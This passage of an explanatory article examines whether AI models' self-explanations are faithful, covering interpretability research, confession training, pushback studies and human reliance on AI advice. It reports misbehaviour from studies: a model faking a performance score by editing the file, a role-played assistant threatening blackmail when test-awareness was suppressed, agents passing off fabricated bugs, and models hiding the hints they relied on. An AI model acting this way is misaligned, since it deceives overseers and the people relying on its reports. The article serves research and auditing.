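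Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as something it had meant to say. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well as the text. This is better evidence of self-checking than the photograph experiments gave for people, but it also means that a model can sincerely claim an intention that someone else inserted.

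Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that injection is unlike anything that happens in normal use. Noticing one planted word is also much simpler than knowing that a decision depended on an applicant's postcode rather than her income.

### What a model can put into words

If a model can report some of its internal states, it would be useful to know which ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to separate the activity a model can put into words from the rest. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

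They looked for the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later on. To find it, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, which determine the scores of possible next words. They then averaged this over many positions in 1,000 passages of text:

J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

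J is a Jacobian matrix, a large table with one such ratio for each pair of activations. Multiplying the model's current activations by J and turning the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many passages helps pick out what the model *could* talk about, rather than what it is about to say in one particular passage. The researchers call this tool the J-lens, and the part of the activity it picks out the J-space. The J-space holds around 25 concepts at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

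In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was high on the list. The researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, and the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

That shows the J-space affects reports, but other activity might affect them just as much. To test this, the researchers split the vectors for many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside made up only 6–7% of the typical vector's variation. Swapping only that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger part outside the J-space, with the same strength, did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space fixed. Most of what the model represents about a concept seems to reach its reports only through the J-space, if at all.

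The model can still act on information that its reports don't draw on. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

An experiment with line lengths shows the separation even more clearly. The model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same width, and it broke its own lines in the right places. It must have tracked the length of each line to do this, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

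The model's report and its behaviour therefore used different copies of the same information. The report is normally correct because both copies come from the same text, but the model doesn't produce it by reading whatever controls the behaviour. A bank's model might have learned to mark down applications written in clumsy English, and this habit might run as automatically as the line breaks. If asked for its reasons, the model could then give a factor it worked out to answer the question. This example goes beyond what Gurnee and colleagues tested, and they say they can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space.

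Nisbett and Wilson noticed a similar boundary in people, who can often report what came to mind but not how it got there. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the result of each step (21, 42 and 49) rose to the top of the J-lens list in order. The list doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17, and a J-lens list might also miss the two branches that Haiku used to add 36 and 59.

The J-space matters for reasoning in several steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space patterns throughout the text, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and classify a sentence's sentiment, but its accuracy on two-step questions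 fell almost to zero. On school maths problems, it lost much less accuracy when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. Written steps can apparently replace some of the reasoning that would otherwise happen in the J-space, which is a reason to take a chain of thought more seriously on problems that the model can't solve without one.

### What an auditor could get from this

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the company's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that held the score instead. As it typed the false figures, the word "manipulation" appeared in the J-space.

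In another case, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive was having an affair and planning to shut the assistant down. It never resorted to blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A model might likewise ignore a postcode in an obviously artificial test but use it when assessing real applicants, so an auditor should make altered applications as realistic as possible.

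The J-lens lists words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how the model connected them. If "income" and "refuse" appeared together while a model assessed a loan, an auditor would still have to swap or suppress "income" to learn whether it affected the decision. The lens also handles concepts badly if they have no single-word name, and some of its lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that checking the J-space is enough to catch bad behaviour, partly because a well-practised habit might bypass the J-space.

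Nearly all these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but the company invited outside comment, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Training a model to report its own preferences

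Lindsey could check the models' reports because he had chosen the concepts himself. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to something closer to a real decision. They gave models preferences and then asked the models about them.

The researchers began with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. The options in each case differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Each character picked the option with the higher weighted total.

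The researchers then *fine-tuned* the models, that is, trained them further on a smaller set of examples. These were 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. Each example included the option the character preferred but not the weights.

Next, each model made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it was actually using. The estimates were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to imagine making a choice as a character, such as Macbeth, and to state how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers. The model couldn't see any of its choices in these conversations, so it couldn't infer the weights from them.

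The stated weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the original models were asked to guess the fine-tuned models' weights. Their guesses correlated with the real weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' reports.

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on correct statements of the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Then they swapped the halves and averaged the results. The third experiment used 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had learned no special preferences for these characters, so they had to rely on what they had already learned about what such a person would like.

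| Model | Learned preferences, before training on reports | After | Existing preferences, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The improvement carried over to preferences that the researchers had not instilled, as a developer would need for ordinary use. But the third experiment is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first two. The weights were no longer random, so an outsider familiar with Jean Valjean might have guessed many of them, and part of the gain may have come from practice at expressing such guesses as numbers.

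Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may instead have taught the model to produce accurate statements about Macbeth without examining how it chooses. This may matter little to an auditor as long as the statements stay accurate, but it matters more if the model's behaviour later changes and the statements don't. The researchers tested only weighted choices, and don't know whether training on those would help a model report anything else, such as the method it used to add two numbers.

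Two earlier studies that they describe also found that models can report facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers, and each model predicted its own answers better than other models could. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse. A model could pass Binder's test by working out its answer and describing it, without knowing why it gives that answer. The work on weights was an attempt to learn why models answer as they do.

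### How this compares with people

Plunkett and colleagues note that 0.75 is close to the best human figure, the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is rough evidence that models can do this at all, but there are several reasons not to conclude that they do it as well as people.

The 0.80 is an average of separate correlations for each person, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all 100 characters and computed one correlation. The human figure in the first study of homes was 0.65 when pooled that way, or 0.44 without the people who had used a single attribute. The trained models look slightly worse than people when compared with the 0.80, but better when compared with the pooled figures.

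On the other hand, the models could score well just by knowing the direction of each preference. Suppose a model knows whether Macbeth likes or dislikes high ceilings, but has no idea how much, and always answers +50 or −50. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, and the model gets the direction right in a fraction *p* of cases, the correlation will be about

r = 0.87 × (2p − 1)

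Getting only the direction of the weights right 81% of the time gives a correlation of 0.54, and 93% gives 0.75, so the correlations alone don't show that the models knew the size of any weight. Knowing the direction is less useful to people choosing a home, because hardly anyone wants a worse kitchen. They need to know how much the kitchen mattered compared with the home's other features.

The people also had no training in reporting their weights. They had just made the choices in question, and they were describing their own tastes, whereas the models were playing characters. Without training on reports, GPT-4o scored 0.54, and nobody has given people equivalent training to see how much they would improve.

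GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may do better or worse. In the more recent tests in *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI assistants in general, so newer models won't necessarily have this ability. A developer who wants to claim the ability for a current model can repeat the GPT-4o experiment on it.

### When explanations earn rewards for pleasing people

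Training on reports worked for Plunkett and colleagues because they knew the right answers. For most decisions nobody knows them, so a person or program grading a model's explanation can judge from the text alone whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

A lending model might sometimes be influenced by postcodes. Some of its explanations mention the postcode, while others mention only income and debt. The grader thinks postcodes are an improper reason and gives low marks to explanations that mention them. After many rounds of this training, the model stops mentioning postcodes. If its decisions still look reasonable, nothing in the training has discouraged it from using postcodes, so its explanations now get better marks even though they reveal less.

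OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a general form of this problem. Developers commonly train models by scoring their answers and reinforcing whatever scores well. A single score has to combine correctness, helpfulness, safety, what users like and other goals, and this can push a model towards behaviour nobody wanted. For example, some sets of training questions reward a confident guess more than an honest "I don't know", and giving too much weight to what users like makes models overly agreeable.

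This argument about incentives doesn't show how much harm pleasing explanations have done in practice. The hint tests provide some related evidence, since models rewarded for following hints hardly ever mentioned them. Those models were rewarded for their answers, so training can lead a model to rely on something it doesn't disclose even when nobody grades its explanations.

The same argument is the main reason not to let automated graders see a model's chain of thought. If a grader penalised the sentence "The professor says C, so I'll find a way to get C", the model could learn to leave out the sentence and still choose C. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that such penalties risk "promoting obfuscation". According to Plunkett and colleagues, who cite that work, researchers widely consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought,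 because this could encourage them to deceive.

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader removes one pressure on the model to clean it up. The text can still leave things out, as the hint tests show, and grading the final answer still shapes the chain of thought indirectly by strengthening whatever steps led to a good mark. Plunkett and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, training models to report accurately on things researchers can measure, in the hope that the models' chains of thought will also become more faithful.

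### Confessions

OpenAI has tried scoring a model's honesty separately from its answers. After the model answers, it is told to write a *confession*, a report on whether it did what it was supposed to do. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including implied ones, assesses whether it followed each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. During training, a separate grader scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the answer's score, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

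Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the offence.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes the letter and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. A careless grader might believe the labels. In its confession, the model reports that it tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

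OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage seems to count all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it understates the share of violations that went unconfessed. If a model misbehaved in 20 cases out of 100 and hid 4 of them, its rate would be 4%, but it would have hidden a fifth of its violations.

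OpenAI got a more surprising result when it deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool for both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse while their grades went up, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model was admitting nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will fool a grader, though it calls this a key assumption. The assumption seems reasonable when the evidence is in the text, as with the length of a sentence. It is much less obvious when a model reports its reasons, since Haiku had no trouble producing a consistent but false story about carrying the 1.

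A confession also differs from a causal account because it covers whether the model followed its instructions. OpenAI itself says that the chain of thought is the better place to look for how a model reached an answer. A bank could instruct the model "Do not take the postcode into account", so that using the postcode becomes a violation to confess. But according to OpenAI, nearly all the violations that confessions missed involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model didn't realise it had made. If the postcode influenced the model but the model didn't represent that influence in a form it could report, it could not confess to it.

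OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. The 4.4% applies to a model with this special training, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy from an ordinary model asked to list its own failings.

### Published rules, and training a model to act on them

Peters objected that an AI system's reasons don't commit it to anything, because stating a reason has no effect on its later decisions. Gurnee and colleagues found a form of training that partly creates such an effect. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained the model to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the principles the company wants Claude to follow. They trained the model only on these reflections, not on better behaviour in the tasks themselves.

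The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 cases, the model had to write a progress summary as an agent that had failed to find a software bug, created one, and passed it off as real. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the fake bug as genuine. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

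Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in the J-space. Suppressing the patterns for 176 such words brought the first score back up to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. Most of the improvement in honesty therefore depended on those patterns. In the role-plays, suppressing a similar set raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, which makes the result harder to interpret.

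So training that changes what a model would say about its conduct can also change the conduct, even in new conversations, because it alters the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this works for anything more specific than a general concern with ethics. A bank shouldn't assume that training a model to say "income and debt decide the outcome" would make it decide on that basis.

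OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The October 2025 edition listed expressing uncertainty as one way for a model to limit the damage from its mistakes. According to the *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and changed the guidance on questions that rest on false or unsupported premises.

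Rules like these describe what a developer is aiming for, and models don't always follow them. OpenAI reports on its Alignment Blog that, in tests across the Model Spec as a whole, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Rules about self-explanation are harder to enforce than most because a grader can't tell from a reply whether the stated reasons were the real ones, though the grader can see whether the model admitted to being unsure. A bank choosing a model can ask the developer whether graders scored the model's explanations during training and, if so, how the graders knew what had caused its decisions.

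## Questioning the system in conversation

Most people who use an AI system can't look inside it or retrain it, but they can ask it questions. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, argue that asking good questions may do more for everyday trust than knowing how a system works internally.

Chater and Myers point out that people are opaque to one another too. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections, and nobody inspects a colleague's before working with her. People also make up reasons for their actions without realizing it. They get along anyway, Chater and Myers argue, because they don't take one another's reasons at face value. They probe and challenge them, and notice when someone's story changes. *Interactive explainability* means treating an AI system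 the same way. Chater and Myers want people to keep doing this for as long as they use a system, and not leave it to safety tests before release. They still think researchers should study the internal workings of models, for safety and for tracing faults.

The article presents an argument but no experiment. It also doesn't specify which questions belong in the same conversation and which need a new one. This matters because a model can easily make its later answers agree with earlier ones in the same conversation.

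### The questions to ask

The proposal can be turned into a procedure with five steps:

1. Vary an assumption. Change one fact in the case, leave the rest alone, and have the system decide again in a new conversation. It helps to do this before hearing the system's reasons, because a questioner who has heard them may vary only what they mention.
2. Ask for the justification, and press for one that could turn out to be false. "She has more payroll experience" makes a prediction about other cases. "She is the stronger candidate overall" doesn't.
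3. Put related questions in new conversations. Before each one, write down the reply that the justification predicts.
4. Confront the system with any contradiction. Quote both replies, and don't hint at which one you prefer.
5. Check whether later decisions fit what the system said in reply.

The first and third steps are small versions of the formal tests of faithfulness. In conversation, a person can also choose each question based on the last reply.

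### Ranking two applicants

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a language model to rank applicants for a payroll manager job. The model ranks Dana first and Omar second. Dana has eight years of payroll experience and Omar has five. Omar also spent two years out of work, caring for his mother.

A personnel officer runs the same applications again in ten new conversations, and Dana comes first in nine. Then she removes the career gap from Omar's application and runs them ten more times, and Omar comes first in eight.

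She returns to the original conversation and asks for the justification. The model replies that Dana's longer experience decided the matter and that the gap played no part. The officer works out what this predicts and asks some more questions, ten times each, always in new conversations. With her first twenty runs included, the count looks like this:

| What she changes or asks | Reply the stated reason predicts | Consistent | Inconsistent |
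|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Dana first | 9 | 1 |
| Reverses the order of the applications | Dana first | 9 | 1 |
| Asks which of the two is weaker | Omar | 8 | 2 |
| Swaps their years of experience | Omar first | 3 | 7 |
| Deletes Omar's career gap | Dana first | 2 | 8 |

In total, 31 of the 50 replies (62%) are consistent with the stated reason. That figure means very little, because she could raise it by asking more questions like the first three. The replies to those questions show only that the ranking is stable, and they would be the same if the model had cited Dana's handwriting instead. Only the last two rows test the reason, and just 5 of their 20 replies are consistent with it.

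Omar came first in one of the ten runs with the gap and eight of the ten without it. Ten runs per question is a small number but enough here, because if the gap made no difference, chance would produce a split that lopsided about three times in a thousand. Omar has less experience than Dana, so something else in his application must favour him, but these questions don't show what it is.

Next the officer shows the model the counts. The model's reply contains an apology, an admission that it gave the gap too much weight, and a promise to disregard career gaps in future. To test this new claim, she copies the promise into the model's instructions and takes ten new pairs of applicants, with a gap in one application from each pair. Deleting the gap changes which applicant ranks higher in six pairs, while rerunning the pairs unchanged does so in one, so the gap still affects the ranking despite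 the new instruction. She decides to replace the employment dates in each application with the total years of experience before giving it to the model. She can do this without learning why the gap counted.

### Does an explanation help anyone predict the next answer?

Someone who believed the model's account of Dana and Omar would have predicted its replies badly, so the account lacked what researchers call *counterfactual simulatability*. An explanation has this property if it helps people predict how the system would answer a changed question. Researchers usually measure it as the share of predictions people get right with the explanation minus the share they get right without it.

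Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers to yes-or-no questions. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model answered no. The follow-up was whether they could if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. Participants had to predict the model's answer to the follow-up, regardless of what they thought was true. In the first phase they saw only the original question and answer, and in the second they also saw the model's explanation.

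The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models a lot, and the explanations came from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. With about 700 questions in each phase, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, or to practice, since the phase with explanations came second. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On questions that changed a background assumption, such as the one about the altered Oscars, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

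Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that applied to the follow-up. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible American pupils free or cheap lunches, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils could count on lunch at school. Explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led a participant to abandon a correct prediction.

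Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and the models seemed to benefit far more than the people did. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and the researchers counted declining as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. It guessed on 77% of the questions without the explanation and 92% with it, but the accuracy of its guesses rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, so roughly half of the gain comes from counting declined questions as wrong.

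GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may write more useful explanations. Still, people who had read an explanation felt much surer of what the model would do next but were hardly any better at predicting it, which is a good reason not to stop at the second step of the procedure.

### What happens when the questioner pushes back

The fourth step, confronting the system, can go wrong if a model changes its answer just because someone objected. In work from 2024, models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user asked "Are you sure?", though current models vary widely.

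Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The challenges did not depend on whether the model had been right. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in the rest. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40%. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions had been correct, so a model that gave way on those questions nearly always made its answer worse.

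Apologies were a poor guide to whether the models had changed their answers. A third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the claim unchanged, compared with 68% of replies without one. Alnasser and colleagues warn that a user may mistake the apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered.

The wording of the challenge mattered too. The model kept to its advice 9 percentage points more often than average when the user attacked the evidence for it ("That's baseless"), and 7 points less often than average when the user questioned its right to advise at all. A questioner who wants to learn something should therefore ask about the evidence, not about the model's right to give advice.

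Newer models seem to resist pressure better. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models with the same scripted users, who repeated a demand over four turns. One user, a maths teacher, insisted that 5 × 9 is 54, and another wanted a doctor's note for a sick day he hadn't taken from work. Newer and more capable models gave way less often, with correlations of about −0.65 to −0.7 between capability and giving way. But only two of the nine scenes concerned facts, and Parikh decided what counted as giving way. For example, all nine of the OpenAI models released in 2026 failed a scene in which a student plans to leave nursing school, one semester before finishing, to run an online shop. They typically warned her twice, then apologised for the warnings when she asked them to be happy for her, which some readers would call kindness.

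An argument can change a model's answer even when the user doesn't insist. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), seven models first answered a multiple-choice question correctly and then saw a short argument for a wrong option, with no sign that the user disagreed. They switched to a wrong answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 23.4% of cases. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models keep their correct answers. When the researchers added to the prompt that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session, every model switched more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%.

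This complicates interactive explainability. Chater and Myers recommend challenges such as "but yesterday you said the opposite", which may push the model towards whatever it supposedly said yesterday. The personnel officer can check for this because she has real replies of both kinds. In one new conversation, she quotes a reply that put Dana first as the model's earlier view, and in another she quotes one that put Omar first. If the model agrees with the quoted reply both times, she learns nothing about the applicants from its response to the challenge.

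Pushing back pays only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both rates for two very small models. Pushback turned about 42% of their right answers wrong and about 13% of their wrong answers right. If such a model starts with 70 right answers out of 100, pushback spoils about 29 of them and repairs 4, which leaves 45. In general, when a share *p* of the first answers is right, pushback helps only if

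0.13 × (1 − p) > 0.42 × p

which means that *p* has to be below about 24%. Larger models will have different rates, but an organisation can measure its own system's two rates on cases where it knows the answers.

A model can change its answer without changing its reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged reasoning models eight times in a row. When Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, first switched from a right answer to a wrong one on multiple-choice questions, its chain of thought still arrived at the right answer about half the time. In one case, after the user asked only "Are you sure?" about the location of tonsil tissue, the chain of thought concluded that the answer was C, but the model answered D.

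A questioner who can see the chain of thought should look for mismatches between it and the model's answer. Accuracy fell when Li and colleagues tried to make the two match. After repeated challenges, the chain of thought contained the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer. A mismatch is therefore best treated as a sign that a person should check the case. Turning off the chain of thought is not a solution either, since the model then abandoned 30% of its right answers on one set of questions, compared with 12% when it was on.

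### Fluent admissions of error

In the invented case, the model admitted its mistake gracefully and then repeated it. There is some real evidence that people can learn little about a model's judgement from a good admission of error. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models read three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old had mentioned his wish for ice hockey tickets, so a model that relied on stereotypes would get both wrong.

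In 603 sessions, the models then learned the true ages and had to explain what had led to their original choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, and began 108 of them by thanking the user. Yet when the models saw the three texts without any introduction, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. It got 0.69 matches right per session, where random guessing would average 1, and its average stated confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 2.83 right with an average confidence of 67%, and mentioned stereotyping in 18 of 96 explanations.

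How readily a model criticised itself seems to have had little to do with how accurately it judged. GPT-4o was nearly as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4 but mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. A model that makes more mistakes has more errors to criticise, which might account for some of the difference in self-criticism between models.

Lee didn't give the models another set of texts after they had explained their errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanation would have improved their next attempt in the same conversation. It couldn't have affected other sessions, because each began without any record of the others. The evidence is also limited to three short texts and a count of words, and Lee had no human judges for comparison. Someone questioning a system can easily add the missing test by giving the model a similar case right after it admits an error, and another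 in a new conversation.

### What people have that the system lacks

Chater and Myers acknowledge that a sufficiently capable system could pass every check and still be unreliable in ways that matter. A coherent system "may actively be attempting to deceive us". A false account can also pass without any deception, as Haiku's story about carrying the 1 would. Suppose the payroll model had explained its ranking by saying that Dana's experience was more recent. Deleting Omar's career gap also makes his experience look more recent, so the change in the ranking would have fitted this explanation even if the model was penalising people who had been out of work.

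People can mislead a questioner too, but questioning works better on them for reasons that don't apply to machines. One reason, according to Chater and Myers, is that people have the same kind of brain, the same evolutionary history and similar experience of living in a body, so a listener has some grounds for thinking that another person's stated reason reflects the real one. The listener lacks those grounds when a language model gives the same reason in the same words.

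Concern for their reputation also gives people the motive that Peters described for living up to their stated reasons, but a model has no job or standing to lose. The company that sells the model does have a reputation, but it will rarely learn that the model contradicted in one private conversation what it said in another.

A recruiter can also remember a colleague's correction and act on it the next day, and the colleague will notice if she doesn't. A model normally loses the correction when the conversation ends. It may also be answering thousands of other people, who cannot see each other's replies and so cannot compare them. An employer can partly make up for this by keeping its questions and the replies in one place and repeating the questions whenever the developer updates the model.

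## Presenting answers so that people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones

Few people have time to question a system about every case. A doctor with a long list of X-rays sees the system's answer, perhaps with a reason or a percentage beside it, and accepts or overrules it. What the designer puts on the screen can affect her decision. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

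### Measuring reliance on a hundred cases

Counting how often people agree with a system is a poor measure, because someone who agrees with everything gets a perfect score. It is more useful to ask people for their own answer before they see the system's, and then work out two shares:

- *Adoption* is the share of correct advice that people take up when their own first answer was wrong.
- *Resistance* is the share of wrong advice that people turn down when their own first answer was right.

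Suppose a doctor checks 100 X-rays for fractures, and later scans show which answers were right. Alone, she is right in 70 cases. The system is right in 80, and both are right in 60.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

When the two agree, she has no reason to change her answer, so she ends up right in 60 of those cases and wrong in 10. Her score depends on the other 30. If she adopts 15 of the 20 correct corrections and rejects 4 of the 10 wrong ones, she gets 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 right answers, nine more than she would get alone but one fewer than the system would. With a different display, she adopts 14 and rejects 8, which gives her 82. With perfect reliance, she would adopt all 20 correct corrections and reject all 10 wrong ones, which would give her 90.

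She does better than the system only if she overrules it correctly more often than mistakenly. She scored 79 when she overruled it correctly 4 times and mistakenly 5 times, and 82 when she overruled it correctly 8 times and mistakenly 6 times.

Adding the two shares together also helps show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who can't, and follows the system in 70% of disagreements, will have an adoption of 70% and a resistance of 30%, which add up to 100%. That person would score 60 + 14 + 3 = 77. The doctor's shares add up to 115% when she scores 79 and to 150% when she scores 82. If a new display raises adoption by ten points and lowers resistance by ten, people follow the system more often but are no better at spotting its errors.

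### Explanations in earlier trials

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. According to GlobeNewswire's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release on their study, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The average pair was in much the same position as the doctor who scored 79. Pairs most often fell short on decisions such as diagnosing patients or spotting faked videos. On creative work, such as producing text and images, they often did better than either alone.

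Comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test, since an organisation may not know beforehand which will be better. Few of these experiments are likely to have used chatbots like today's, but more recent work with professionals has also had disappointing results. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, features an interview with Alex Moehring, a researcher who gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists and found little of the gain people expect.

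Designers had hoped that explanations would show people when to doubt the system. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 by having people judge whether a text was positive and answer logic questions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) reports that people and AI together did better than either alone, but that explanations added no benefit over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

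Fok and Weld also explain why some other trials made explanations look better than they were. The AI in those trials was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the AI's advice more often would raise their accuracy, even an explanation that persuaded them to stop thinking. Such an explanation does harm when the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

### Explanations written by language models

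Language models write far more fluent explanations than the older systems did. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such explanations affect students, with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the US law school admission test.

The puzzles showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. In a first study, 27 students chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

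Other students then used one display each, with 20 students in each group. Everyone answered ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Because these students gave no first answer, the researchers could not calculate adoption and resistance. Instead, they measured how often students agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they *recovered*, meaning they gave the right answer when the AI was wrong. Recovery is harder to interpret than resistance, because a student who fails to recover might have got the question wrong without the AI too.

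| Task and display | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
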